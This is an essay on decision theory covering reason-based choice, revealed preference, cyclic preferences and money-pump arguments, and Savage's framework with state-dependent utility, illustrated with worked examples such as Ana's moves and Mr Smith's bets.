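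Dietrich and List derive this picture from two conditions. First, she is indifferent between options that have the same properties in M. Second, her ranking of two options stays the same if she starts to attend to a further property that neither has. Together these conditions guarantee a single weighing relation, provided that the overlap between any two of her possible states of attention is also a possible state.

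This account can also cover Sen's guest. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) explain that the properties may include facts about the setting, such as whether taking a fruit would break a local rule of manners. Because the same properties recur in new combinations, Dietrich and List can predict choices in settings nobody has yet observed, which we can't do if every menu creates new options.

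An obvious objection is that we don't know which properties a person has in mind. If we may pick a new set M for each choice, we can explain almost anything, and the triviality objection returns. Dietrich and List accept that they need extra assumptions, as scientists usually do, and show that weak ones are enough to make the theory testable. For example, if nobody attends to more than three properties at once, a person's ranking at any one time can have at most eight levels, because three properties make only eight combinations. That is a good answer to the triviality objection, but we still need psychology to find out which properties are salient to someone, and we can't infer them from the choices we want to explain.

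A further difficulty arises when the chooser changes. Suppose Ana's flat is near concerts and the village cottage is quiet, and she ranks "near concerts" above "quiet" and "quiet" above having neither property. While she considers both properties, she prefers the flat. If she stops thinking about concerts after some years in the village, nothing about the flat appeals to her, and she prefers the cottage. A single weighing relation therefore accounts for her preferences before and after the move, but it doesn't settle whether she should move. That depends on whether concerts should count, and she will answer that question differently in the city and in the village.

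Dietrich and List also consider how an economist might keep the ranking of options fixed by describing the options more finely and treating each apparent change of preference as a response to new information. They doubt that this works in general. Information only rules possibilities out, so it can't easily explain why someone switches back and forth between two rankings. The chooser would also need beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of finely described options, which is implausible for a human.

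### Ranking whole histories

That worry is greatest when the options are complete histories of the world, because nobody ever chooses between two such histories or feels a preference between them. If Ana had to rank two histories of the rest of her life, she would presumably rank them by how she feels about the things in them, such as quiet evenings, concerts and visits to her sister. It then looks as if her real preferences are about those things, and a theorist has built the ranking of histories from them.

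Defenders of the standard view reply that a ranking of histories need not be so detailed. Ana doesn't care where each particle was in 10,000 BC, so she is indifferent between histories that differ only in that way, and we can treat them as one. We can go on merging histories until only the differences that matter to her are left. Histories are also useful when timing matters. Someone who likes to wear red on weekdays and green at weekends has no single ranking of shirts, but she can rank weeks. By the same reasoning, someone who pays to switch from option to option until she is back where she started may enjoy the switching itself.

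I think the reply succeeds against the complaint about needless detail, but merging histories has its own costs.

We can merge two histories only if we already know that Ana is indifferent between them. For instance, we could ignore where she lives when studying her ranking of cars only if that ranking were preferentially independent of place, and it isn't.

The options that Ana actually faces also contain histories that she does not rank equally. "Ana moves to the village" covers some in which she thrives and others in which she is lonely. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave such a group E the average utility of the histories w in it, weighted by how probable each would be if E were true:

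U(E) = Σ P(w | E) U(w).

Ana's preference for moving therefore depends on both her beliefs and her ranking of histories. Someone who sees her move can't tell whether she likes village life more than other people do or just expects it to go better.

### What revealed preferences are preferences over

The method of revealed preference requires the same options to appear in more than one choice. Schwarz (2019), in *Objects of revealed preference*, argues that this conflicts with describing them fully. Suppose you take an apple and leave a banana. You may prefer apples, or you may have wanted to leave the banana for someone else, or you may like to take whatever is on the left. If we don't want to prejudge what you care about, we have to describe your option as something like taking an apple, on a Monday afternoon in Paris, when the alternative was a banana. But you will never face that option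 again, so we can't compare this choice with any other.

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that people care only about bundles of goods. The same options, such as apples and bananas, then recur, and the method works. But people also care about what they leave for others and where they are, so the resulting utility function often misrepresents their values.

People can also be wrong about what they are choosing, as Romeo was. If you suspect the apple is made of wax, you may take the banana even though you prefer apples. Thoma suggests describing the options in a way that fits the chooser's beliefs. Schwarz replies with a case in which you know one cup holds water and the other petrol, but are mistaken about which is which. You believe that "taking a cup of petrol" is one of your options, and it is what you do, yet you don't prefer petrol.

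Schwarz himself proposes treating each act as a gamble, which leads to an apple if the thing is an apple and to a lump of wax if it is wax. To work out where the act leads in each case, we need a description of it that fits both, such as "taking the thing that looks like an apple". These descriptions can't be the objects of preference themselves, because how much you want the thing that looks like an apple depends on what you think it is. They only connect what you do with the outcomes you care about. We still have to decide how finely to describe those outcomes, and Schwarz knows of no good way to do that.

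## Cycles and money pumps when each choice moves the chooser

Suppose Ana moves from the city to a village, two years later to a seaside town, and two years after that back to the city. She pays a removal firm each time, and each time she could have stayed. If every move reveals a preference, she prefers the village to the city, the seaside to the village, and the city to the seaside. No transitive ordering fits these choices, because the first two preferences would require her to prefer the seaside to the city. We could split the three places into finer options until the cycle disappeared, but we could do that for any behaviour, so it wouldn't explain hers.

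### What a cycle of choices can mean

Ana might really have a cyclic ranking. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book on whether such rankings are irrational, mentions one way in which a person with settled views can acquire one. She compares options on three criteria and prefers whichever does better on at least two of them. Suppose Ana ranks the places like this:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
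|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | seaside | village | city |
| Nearness to her sister | village | city | seaside |
| Concerts | city | seaside | village |

Ana prefers the seaside to the village for its scenery and concerts, the village to the city for its scenery and nearness to her sister, and the city to the seaside for its nearness to her sister and its concerts. She would have this cycle of preferences wherever she lived.

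But Ana's three moves took four years. Block and Barnett, in *Transitivity and the Money Pump*, object to transitivity in economics because the choices in a cycle happen at different times, and tastes may change in between. If Ana tires of any place after two years, she may have a consistent ordering at every moment but a different one before each move. Ferreira and Gravel (2017), in *Choice with Time*, therefore attach a date to each choice. In one of their models preferences change, and in another people form them by trial and error. Ana may have tried all three places, found that the city suited her best, and gone back, which would explain one trip around the cycle but not several.

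A cycle can also be part of a plan. A commuter goes from her house to the train, then to the office, and then back home. Her leaving home to catch the train doesn't show that she likes being on the train more than being at home.

Some cycles result from mistakes. Suppose someone ranks three foods in a strict order but, when offered any two, picks the one she prefers with probability p, independently each time. Her choices from the three pairs will form a cycle with probability p(1 − p), which is 16 per cent when p is 0.8. Hunger may make such mistakes rarer. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports that marmosets had much the same food preferences whether or not they were hungry, but violated transitivity less often when hungry.

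In other animal experiments, a change in the chooser explains the inconsistency better. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (2004), Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik examined reported violations of economic rationality, a broader category than cycles. They produced such violations by changing only the animals' energy reserves, and the violations disappeared when they removed the differences in reserves. *Are Animals As Irrational As Humans?* (2004), a summary of the study, explains that people can be told about their options, but animals have to learn about them through training. An experimenter can therefore change an animal's condition unintentionally.

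### Sixty dollars for the same job

A money-pump argument tries to show that a pattern of preferences is irrational. It describes a situation in which someone with those preferences, though otherwise rational, would knowingly pay for something she could have kept for free. Gustafsson opens with an example from 1955, in which a dean has three contracts on his desk:

- full professor at $5,000
- associate professor at $5,500
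- assistant professor at $6,000

A job candidate prefers a full professorship to an associate professorship, and an associate professorship to an assistant professorship, because each step up brings more prestige for only slightly less money. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because the assistant job pays a lot more. She starts with the offer of a full professorship. The dean hints that she could be an assistant professor for $20, and she pays. She pays another $20 to become an associate professor, and a third $20 to become a full professor. She is now back to the offer she started with, but has $60 less, and the dean is hinting at the assistant professorship again.

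The argument does not cover every failure of transitivity, because the classic version applies only to cycles of strict preference, as Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. The coffee drinker who is indifferent between each cup and the next, but prefers the first to the last, has no such cycle. The standard theorems about expected utility also do not mention exploitation. EJT stresses in *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on debates about AI safety, that anyone who thinks exploitation makes violating the axioms irrational needs a separate argument, such as a money pump.

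### Wanting to be somewhere and moving there

The dean's scheme works because the candidate never considers where the trades are leading. In *a confusion about preference orderings*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that the candidate loses money because of this, not because her preferences are cyclic.

The post draws preferences as arrows between world states and assumes that a world state includes everything the agent cares about. An arrow from one state to another could mean that the agent would rather be in the second, or that it will move there if it can. These meanings differ once the agent plans ahead. Suppose Ana prefers a cottage to her flat, and her flat to a caravan. She still leaves the flat for the caravan, because she has to live there for a year while she builds the cottage. An observer who assumed that she always moves to a state she prefers would wrongly conclude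 that she prefers the caravan to the flat. The two meanings coincide only for an agent that never looks beyond the next step, which computer scientists call a greedy agent.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, has separate terms for the things that the arrows combine.

| Term | Meaning | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | how good it is to be in a state, wherever it leads | each year: flat 5, caravan 1, cottage 8 |
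| Transitions | which states she can reach from which | flat to caravan, caravan to cottage or back to flat |
| Value | the most reward she can collect from a state onwards | with ten years left: caravan 73, flat 70 |
| Policy | what she does in each state | leave the flat at once |

If r(s) is the reward for a year in state s, the value of being there with n years left is

Vₙ(s) = r(s) + max Vₙ₋₁(s′),

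where the maximum covers the states s′ she can be in next year, including s if she can stay, and V₀ is zero. A year in the caravan followed by nine in the cottage gives 1 + 72 = 73. A year in the flat gives 5, and the best sequel is a year in the caravan and eight in the cottage, which brings the total to 70. Now suppose the council refuses permission to build. The best Ana can do from the caravan is to go back to the flat after a year, for a total of 46, while staying in the flat gives 50. She stays, although her rewards are exactly what they were.

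If "preference" meant value, we would have to say the council changed Ana's preferences about caravans. nostalgebraist rejects that usage because it confuses what someone wants with what she can get. The word fits reward better, though an observer sees only what Ana does and has to infer her rewards from it.

nostalgebraist then applies the distinction to money pumps. If a state really includes everything that matters, an agent that goes from A to B to C and back to A has lost nothing, even on its ten-thousandth trip. To get a loss, we have to put money into the states. The candidate then starts as a full professor with, say, $100 and ends as a full professor with $40. She would like to go back to the start, but nobody will hand her $60. That is a fact about the world, and if she plans ahead she can take it into account and refuse to trade. If she can't plan ahead, she would also turn down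 the caravan, and her ranking of homes has no cycle in it.

One commenter replies that the trouble with a cyclic ranking is simpler. A person with such a ranking can't say which of A, B and C she wants, because whichever she names, she would rather have another. A traveller who wants to keep going from Chicago to New York to San Francisco and back to Chicago may be wasteful, but she does know what she wants. nostalgebraist partly concedes the point in a footnote, which suggests that planning may be impossible to define for cyclic preferences. Ana can compare plans by adding up rewards, but the candidate can't, because numerical rewards can't represent a cyclic ranking.

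### Pumps for people who plan ahead

Planning does not always prevent the loss. Another commenter imagines a diner with cyclic tastes in pizza, whose waiter lets her change her order for $1 a fixed number of times. The commenter thinks that if she knows the number, she will refuse until the last offer and lose only $1. But she can lose more if each offer is for the next flavour round the cycle. Suppose she prefers olive to mushroom, pepper to olive and mushroom to pepper, and a few dollars don't affect these preferences. She has ordered mushroom, and there will be three offers.

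She can work out what to do by backward induction, which means predicting her last choice and reasoning back from it. She will switch at the last offer, whatever she has ordered by then. If she refused the first offer, switching at the second will get her pepper and refusing will get her olive, so she switches. If she accepted the first, switching at the second will get her mushroom and refusing will get her pepper, so again she switches. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to three switches and mushroom, while refusing it leads to two switches and pepper. She prefers mushroom, so she accepts all three offers and pays $3 for the pizza she first ordered.

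This pump has the same structure as the one in Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000). Its weakness is that the diner has to predict what she would do after refusing an offer, when refusing would be a mistake by her own reasoning. Perhaps someone who has just made a mistake should not trust herself to choose well next. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) avoids this problem with a pump that takes the money at the start. In the dean's office, the candidate would start with the contract for a full professorship, and the dean would announce three offers. If she accepted any of them, the matter would be closed.

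1. She pays $20 and keeps the full professorship.
2. She swaps it for the associate professorship.
3. She swaps it for the assistant professorship.

If she refuses all three offers, she keeps the full professorship and pays nothing. But at the last offer she would take the assistant professorship, which she prefers to the full one. The second offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and she would take associate. So the first is a choice between a full professorship with $20 less and an associate professorship, and she pays the $20 for a contract she already held, even though she looked ahead correctly. Because she stops at once under backward induction, the argument needs to assume only that she chooses well, and expects to, at points she can reach without a mistake. With further rounds of the same kind, Gustafsson increases her total payment to more than a million dollars.

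She could escape the pump by resolving at the outset to refuse every offer and keeping to that plan. *Money Pump with Foresight* grants that nobody can exploit such a resolute chooser, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness. Gustafsson argues further that resoluteness would be irrational, because at the last offer she would have to turn down the contract she prefers to honor a decision that no longer serves any purpose. She could also escape by changing her preferences to match her plan, but then they would no longer be cyclic.

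In *Rational choice*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed defends a different way to avoid the money pump. On his account, a person's choices are rational if they never lead her to an outcome that she would have rejected in a direct choice from everything available at the start. She may have cyclic preferences between pairs and still be content with any of the three contracts when she considers them together. She would reject only the full professorship with $20 missing. So at the first offer she should refuse that outcome, rather than compare it with the associate professorship as if nothing else were possible.

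Gustafsson replies that this assumes what it needs to prove, since backward induction still shows that refusing is a mistake given her preferences. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept. But Ahmed's escape makes it harder to learn from choices. If the candidate follows his advice, we can use her preference for one contract over another to predict what she will do when those are the only two in play, but it may be no help in predicting what she will do in the middle of a longer sequence.

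### Tickets for next Monday

Ana's case is different because we don't yet know whether her ranking is cyclic. A commenter called fbacus offers a way to find out in a reply to nostalgebraist. fbacus holds that preferences are over whole histories of the world, or large groups of them. nostalgebraist had objected that money pumps make no sense on that view, since they involve a series of trades and nobody trades histories. fbacus answers with an example about shirts.

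Suppose the person who wears red on weekdays and green at weekends pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and every Monday. Each week she ends up in the shirt she started with and has $2 less. Nobody has exploited her, because each payment lets her wear the shirt she likes on the days she likes it.

Now suppose the day is fixed. She holds a ticket for a red shirt to wear next Monday, and for weekdays she prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. She swaps the red ticket for a yellow one and the yellow one for a green one, then pays $1 to swap the green one for a red one. She will still wear red on Monday, but she has a dollar less. If she cares only about her money and what she wears on which day, she is worse off by her own standards.

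The tickets work because nothing else changes while she trades. She hasn't worn any of the shirts, so she can't have got bored with them, and the tickets are all for the same Monday. A taste for variety can't produce the cycle. If she likes a change from whatever she wore the day before, what she wears on Sunday determines her ranking for Monday, and swapping tickets doesn't change that. She will trade until she holds the ticket she likes best and then stop.

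Planning ahead may not protect her either. Another commenter describes someone who holds a voucher for A at a fixed future date but prefers B. A stranger offers her a voucher for B in exchange for her voucher and a little cash, and she knows nothing about what trades may follow. If her preference doesn't lead her to accept, it is hard to see what it would lead her to do. If she had known that the offers would take her round in a circle, she could have considered whether to take part, but then the dean could use tickets too and charge her at the start.

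To test Ana, we could offer her tickets for next January in the city, the village or the seaside town. Unlike a shirt, a month in the village might lead to a job there, and she might choose that ticket for its prospects, as she chose the caravan. Each ticket must therefore also fix what happens afterwards, for instance by returning her to the same flat on 1 February with no lasting ties. We make all the offers in one afternoon, each for a small fee. Whichever ticket she holds, she will live in the same place until January, so if she moved because she tires of places, she will settle on one ticket. If she compares places by the two-out-of-three rule, she will keep trading round the circle until she notices what is happening. If her cycle was a series of slips, it won't reliably recur when we repeat the offers.

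The test could mislead us if Ana became attached to whichever ticket she was holding, a status quo bias that Ferreira and Gravel's third model allows for. This bias would make her trade less, so it might hide a cycle but would not easily create one. The tickets also show only what Ana wants now for January, which may differ from what she will want then.

### When earlier trades change the ranking

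The argument that Gustafsson gives against cyclic preferences rests on several assumptions:

- The chooser knows in advance what offers she will face, and her preferences stay the same throughout.
- If she prefers x to y, there is some small cost she would bear and still prefer x.
- What she should choose at any point depends only on what she can still reach from there. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability.
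- She reasons by backward induction, at least at points she can reach without a mistake.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
- If certain preferences would force someone to be irrational in any possible situation, they are irrational even if she never meets that situation.
- The outcomes can occur in the order that the pump requires.

Ana's moves may change her preferences. Gustafsson anticipates the objection that people are free to revise their preferences, and replies that if someone has to drop a cycle to avoid exploitation, that shows the cycle was at fault. This is a good answer to the candidate in the dean's office, but it doesn't apply to Ana if her preferences formed an ordering in each place, because then she never had a cycle to drop.

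The claim that Ana paid for something she could have kept is also in doubt. It holds only if the city she returns to is the same as the one she left, except that she has paid to move. After four years, her friends may have moved away and she may find the noise harder to bear. Like Broome, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same only if rationality requires indifference between them. He thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, that one could once have had something for free, since that loss is in the past. But Ana would go on missing her friends, so by his own rule the city she left and the city she returns to are different outcomes.

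Decision-Tree Separability is harder to judge. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question on an online forum, took it to mean that agents have no memory. That reading is too strong, because an agent may remember everything, provided that the past affects its choice only through what it can still have. Suppose two people can choose between a concert and a country walk, and one of them has lost her taste for concerts after years in a village. If we describe the options only as "concert" and "walk", separability fails, because what each should choose depends on where she has been. If we write "a concert that bores her" into the options, separability holds. But then nobody can still offer Ana the concert she gave up when she left the city, so the outcomes may not be able to occur in the order that the pump requires. Gustafsson himself calls the assumption that they can occur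 in that order substantial.

These failures damage the dean's original scheme, which moves the candidate from contract to contract, but do much less damage to the version that charges her at the start. In that version, accepting any offer ends the offers, so she holds the same contract whenever she chooses, and no earlier trade can have changed her. Like the tickets, it tests her ranking from one position. Suppose that Ana, in the city today, ranks the village first, the seaside second and the city last. If someone asks her for a fee to stay in the city and will otherwise offer her the village and then the seaside, she refuses to pay and takes the village.

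She may still pay the removal firm three times in four years. That need not be irrational, as fbacus accepts, if she likes the history her moves produce. She may prefer those four years, even with the removal bills, to four years in the city. To find out, we would have to ask her how she ranks the two, and her answer before she left might differ from her answer after she came back.

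## When the worth of a prize depends on the state of nature

Ana chose each of her moves, but circumstances also change through events that nobody chooses, such as an illness or a death in the family. These events can alter what money and other prizes are worth to a person, which makes it harder to infer her beliefs from her choices. If someone would rather win £100 if it rains than £100 if it stays dry, she may think rain more likely, or she may think it unlikely but have a leaking roof that would make money more useful to her in wet weather. In the second case her utility is state-dependent, meaning that the same prize is worth more to her in some states of nature than in others.

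### Savage's framework and its constant acts

Leonard Savage gave the standard account of how choices reveal beliefs in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). It has three ingredients:

- States of nature are the ways the world might be. Exactly one is actual, and the chooser doesn't know which.
- Consequences are the things that can happen to her as a result of what she does.
- Acts are her options. Each act assigns a consequence to every state of nature.

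An event is a set of states of nature, such as all those in which it rains. Savage proved that if her ranking of acts is a preference ordering and meets some further conditions, which he called postulates, then there are a probability p and a utility function u such that

f ≽ g if and only if Σ p(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)u(g(s)),

where each sum runs over the states of nature s. (This is the version for finitely many states of nature. Savage's own needs infinitely many.) According to the theorem, only one p fits her choices, and u can vary only in its zero and its unit. It seems to follow that anyone who watches enough of her bets can work out exactly how probable she thinks each event is.

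To construct the utility function, Savage also assumed that for every consequence there is a constant act, which has that consequence in every state of nature. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, show how strange this is in Savage's own examples. In one, a man is finishing an omelette for which his wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he has to decide what to do with a sixth egg, which may be rotten. One possible consequence is a good six-egg omelette, so the assumption requires an act that would produce one even if the sixth egg were rotten.

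In another of Savage's examples, a woman must buy either a tennis racquet or a bathing suit for a picnic, without knowing whether it will be near a tennis court or near water. Her ranking of the two purchases depends on the place, so Savage says that the real consequences are experiences such as "a refreshing swim with friends", not the purchases. She can rank these experiences the same way wherever the picnic is. But then there has to be a constant act that gives her the swim even at a picnic with no water.

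### The man whose wife faces an operation

The mathematician Robert Aumann put a harder case to Savage in a letter that the Belgian economist Jacques Drèze later printed as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). A man's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Can bets on the operation show what he thinks of her chances, when his whole life would be different without her?

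Savage replied that the case misdescribes the consequences, which are combinations such as "$50 and she has recovered" and "$50 and she has died" rather than sums of money. Nobody would expect a husband to value these combinations equally. Defenders of the standard theory used the same redescription for Maurice and the party guest. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, objects that it multiplies the impossible acts, since the theory now needs an act that gives the husband "$50 and she has recovered" even if the operation kills her. It also rules out state-dependent utility by definition. Insurance economists routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health, and others have tried to measure this dependence, so a theory of choice ought to allow for it.

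Baccelli adds details to the case to show what goes wrong. Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, and his wife wants his honest opinion before she agrees to it. She asks a decision theorist to infer his opinion from his bets. Mr Smith has a definite probability in mind and always maximises expected utility. If his wife lives, $x has utility x for him. The table shows four ways he might react if she died, and what the decision theorist would conclude from his bets in each case.

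| Reaction to her death | Utility of $x if she dies | His probability that she lives | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | different beliefs at different stakes |
| Ascetic | −x | 2/3 | her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | the same for every x | 1/2 | she is certain to live |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | she lives with probability 2/3 |

The cautious husband would become more averse to risk if his wife died. Suppose he can bet on either of two events. In the first, his wife dies. In the second, she lives and a spinner with five equal sectors lands on red. He gives the first event probability 1/2 and the second 1/10. If the prize is $100, betting on the spinner is worth 1/10 × 100 = 10 to him and betting on her death is worth 1/2 × √100 = 5, so he bets on the spinner. If the prize is $9, the two bets are worth 0.9 and 1.5, so he bets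 on her death. The decision theorist can't tell from these bets which event he thinks is more likely. His choices violate Savage's fourth postulate, P4, which requires that the size of the prize not affect which event someone would rather bet on. But they aren't irrational, since a man may well be more careful with money after his wife has died.

If his wife died, the ascetic husband would give up worldly things and find money a burden. He still prefers a certain dollar to nothing, because 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 is positive. But when the choice affects only what he receives if she dies, he prefers nothing to a dollar. This violates P3, which requires someone who prefers one prize to another to keep that preference when he will receive the prize only if a particular event occurs. P3 makes an exception for null events, for which he doesn't care what he would receive. P4 holds because his utilities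 are proportional to the sums of money, so changing the stakes never reverses his choice between two events. But a $1 bet on his wife's death is worth −1/3 to him, while a $1 bet on something impossible is worth 0. If we inferred his beliefs from his bets, we would conclude that he thinks her death is less likely than something impossible.

Unlike these two husbands, the devastated and downhearted husbands give the decision theorist no warning, because they satisfy all of Savage's postulates. If nothing would matter to Mr Smith after his wife's death, he will pay nothing for a bet that pays only if she dies, and the decision theorist will conclude that he thinks she can't die. Suppose instead that he would enjoy everything half as much after her death, and that he gives her an even chance of survival. Then a $100 bet on her survival is worth 50 to him, and one on her death is worth 25. The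 decision theorist will conclude that he thinks survival is twice as likely as death, and Mrs Smith will go into the operation wrongly believing that her husband gives her a two-thirds chance.

### Why the bets do not settle the probability

The downhearted husband is an instance of a general problem, and the proof takes one line. Let p be the probability that Savage's theorem finds, and let q be any other probability. Assume for simplicity that neither gives probability zero to any state of nature. Then for every act f,

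Σ p(s)u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)]u(f(s)).

If we replace the probabilities p with q and multiply the utility in each state s by p(s)/q(s), every act keeps the same value. The person therefore makes the same choices on either account, however many bets we offer her.

*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) describes someone who is indifferent, for any prize, between winning it if an event E occurs and winning it if E does not occur. Savage would give E probability 1/2. But we can equally give it probability 1/3 if we multiply her utilities by 3/2 when E occurs and by 3/4 when it does not, because each probability times its multiplier is still 1/2 (1/3 × 3/2 and 2/3 × 3/4). Suppose E is Mrs Smith's survival and the person betting is her husband. He may think she has an even chance of surviving and value money equally either way, or he may think she has one chance in three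 and value money twice as much if she lives.

Savage's theorem is still correct. If utility is the same in every state of nature, only one probability fits the choices, but his postulates do not guarantee that utility is the same. P3 requires the person to rank prizes in the same order in every state, and P4 requires her attitude to risk to be the same, but she could satisfy both and still care twice as much about every prize in one state as in another. Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that we could attribute the same beliefs to everyone who satisfies the postulates, for instance that all states are equally likely, and explain all the differences in their behaviour by their utilities.

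Choosing a prize whose value really is constant might avoid the problem, but can be hard, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) showed with an example about currencies. Suppose that a euro will be worth one dollar if E occurs and two dollars if it doesn't. A trader is indifferent between $10 if E occurs and $10 if it doesn't, so if the value of a dollar is constant, she gives E probability 1/2. She is also indifferent between €20 if E occurs and €10 if it doesn't, since each is worth $20 when it pays. If the value of a *euro* is constant, her probability q for E satisfies 20q = 10(1 − q), so q is 1/3. We can't tell from her bets alone which currency to treat as constant.

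Every way of splitting the product into p and u gives the same ranking of prizes within any state of nature that isn't null, the same comparisons of the gaps between those prizes, and the same attitude to risk there. So Mr Smith's bets reveal his conditional preferences, both for the case in which his wife lives and for the case in which she dies, but not how much $100 in one case matters to him compared with $100 in the other. (Economists face a similar problem when they try to compare different kinds of households from what they buy.) The bets do reveal the product of probability and utility, which is enough to predict his other bets or how much insurance he will buy. The decision theorist Robert Nau would be satisfied with these products, but they aren't enough for Mrs Smith, who wants to know what her husband believes.

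### Dropping most of the constant acts

Gaifman and Liu avoid the miraculous omelettes by assuming only two constant acts, a better one c₁ and a worse one c₀, such as winning a fixed prize and keeping the status quo. As in Savage, the person's preferences among bets between these two give the probabilities. To measure the utility of another consequence x on an event E, we take the act that gives x if E occurs and c₀ otherwise. We then find a bet between c₁ and c₀ that the person likes exactly as much. The utility is the probability of getting c₁ in that bet, divided by the probability of E.

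Suppose the cook thinks that the sixth egg is good with probability 0.6, and he is indifferent between getting a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and having a 0.3 chance of c₁. The omelette's utility when the egg is good is then 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. We don't need to know how he would like a six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg, and the utility of a consequence may differ from one event to another. The system covers acts with finitely many consequences and some with infinitely many, which is surely enough for human decisions.

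Mrs Smith still cannot learn what her husband believes from Gaifman and Liu's method, however. The probabilities come from bets between c₀ and c₁, so they are right only if the difference in worth between the two is the same in every state of nature. If c₁ is $100 and c₀ is nothing, the downhearted husband will again seem to give his wife a two-thirds chance. Gaifman and Liu were trying to solve the problem of impossible acts, and the one-line proof applies to their two constant acts as much as to Savage's.

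### When the chooser can influence the event

Drèze proposed a solution that relies on choices alone, but it works only for people who can affect the events they bet on. Insurers call this moral hazard. For example, someone with generous fire insurance may take less care to prevent a fire. In the model Drèze describes in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, a person chooses an act and, at the same time, an unobserved strategy that may influence what happens. She picks the strategy that makes the act most valuable to her.

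This can help, although it sounds like a further complication. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) describes a manager who can speak for or against a colleague's employee, and so give the employee any chance of promotion between 1/4 and 3/4. She will raise the chance to 3/4 if a bet pays her more when the employee is promoted, and lower it to 1/4 if the bet pays her more when he is not.

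Now try to rescale her beliefs as before. We multiply the probability of promotion by a and the probability of no promotion by b, and divide the utilities by the same numbers. For someone with no influence who thinks promotion has an even chance, the new probabilities only have to add up to 1:

a/2 + b/2 = 1.

Many pairs of numbers satisfy this, including a = 2/3 and b = 4/3, which turn probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2 into 1/3 and 2/3. For the manager, the probabilities have to add up to 1 whichever way she uses her influence:

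3a/4 + b/4 = 1 and a/4 + 3b/4 = 1.

The only solution is a = b = 1, so we can't change her probabilities. With n states of nature, the same argument works if she can bring about n linearly independent probability distributions, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

Drèze concluded that influence allows us to separate beliefs from state-dependent utilities by observing choices. He and the economist Aldo Rustichini also held that nothing else does. Baccelli disputes both claims in two papers from the same year. For the sake of argument, he assumes that using influence does not itself make the person worse off, that no state of nature ever has probability zero, and that a finite number of distributions is enough to describe what she can bring about. He also assumes that if the worth of a prize depends on the state of nature, it does so in the same way whichever act she chooses.

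*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* argues that, under these assumptions, influence is not necessary. The calculation for the manager used only the fact that different bets went with different probabilities, which can happen for other reasons. Suppose someone is unsure whether the chance of rain is 1/4 or 3/4, and judges every bet by whichever figure is worse for her, a rule economists call maxmin expected utility. She takes the chance of rain to be 1/4 when she bets on rain, and 3/4 when she bets on dry weather. The same two equations follow, with the same single solution, although she has no influence over the weather.

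This argument does little to help Mrs Smith, because it works only for people who violate the ordinary expected utility rule, and we have assumed that Mr Smith follows it. Baccelli also notes that a cautious person's range of probabilities may reflect her dislike of uncertainty as well as her beliefs, so even when her choices fit only one range, we may not know what she believes.

*Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* argues that influence is not generally sufficient either. Suppose there are three states of nature and the person can vary the probability of each, but the first and third always stay equally likely. Their probabilities are then p, 1 − 2p and p. Multiply them by 1/2, 1 and 3/2, and they still add up to 1 for every p:

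p/2 + (1 − 2p) + 3p/2 = 1.

So we can't tell whether she thinks the first and third states are equally likely, or thinks the first is only one-third as likely but cares three times as much about prizes there. Drèze and Rustichini had written that the probabilities can be uniquely identified if and only if she can influence every state of nature. Here she can influence every state, but the probabilities still can't be identified. She also needs enough freedom to vary the states' probabilities independently.

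The problem is worse if influence takes effort. *Expected Utility in 3D* describes an act that pays 49, 25 or 1, depending on the state of nature, and a person who likes it exactly as much as 25 for certain. She may have no influence, with utility equal to the amount she wins and probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. Her indifference is equally consistent with her having raised the chance of the top prize, giving probabilities of 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, if the effort has spoiled some of her enjoyment, so that her utility from winning x through this act is only √x. Her expected utility is then 5, which is the square root of 25. Baccelli shows that the two changes can cancel out for every act, so that all her choices satisfy Savage's postulates and nobody can see that she has any influence.

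I think Baccelli's other objection is more serious. Even when only one set of probabilities fits the manager's choices, they are her probabilities for promotion *given* what she does to influence it. An observer who wants her expert opinion usually wants to know how likely she thinks promotion is if she does nothing to influence it, and no one has a general method for deriving that from those probabilities.

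### Rankings that no choice could reveal

Mr Smith can't influence the operation anyway. For people in his position, the survey *State-dependent utility and decision theory* suggests using hypothetical preferences. The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler devised the simplest such method, in which we ask Mr Smith to rank lotteries over pairs of a prize and a state of nature. These preferences are unconditional because his circumstances are part of what he ranks. We tell him all the probabilities, so his own opinion of the operation doesn't affect his answers.

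Suppose he is the downhearted husband. We set the utility of "she lives and I have $100" at 100 and the utility of "she dies and I have nothing" at 0. He says that "she lives and I have nothing" would be just as good as an 80 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 20 per cent chance of the worst, so its utility is 80. He also says that "she dies and I have $100" would be just as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best and a 90 per cent chance of the worst, so its utility is 10. An extra $100 therefore adds 20 to his utility if she lives but only 10 if she dies, which we could not have learned from his bets.

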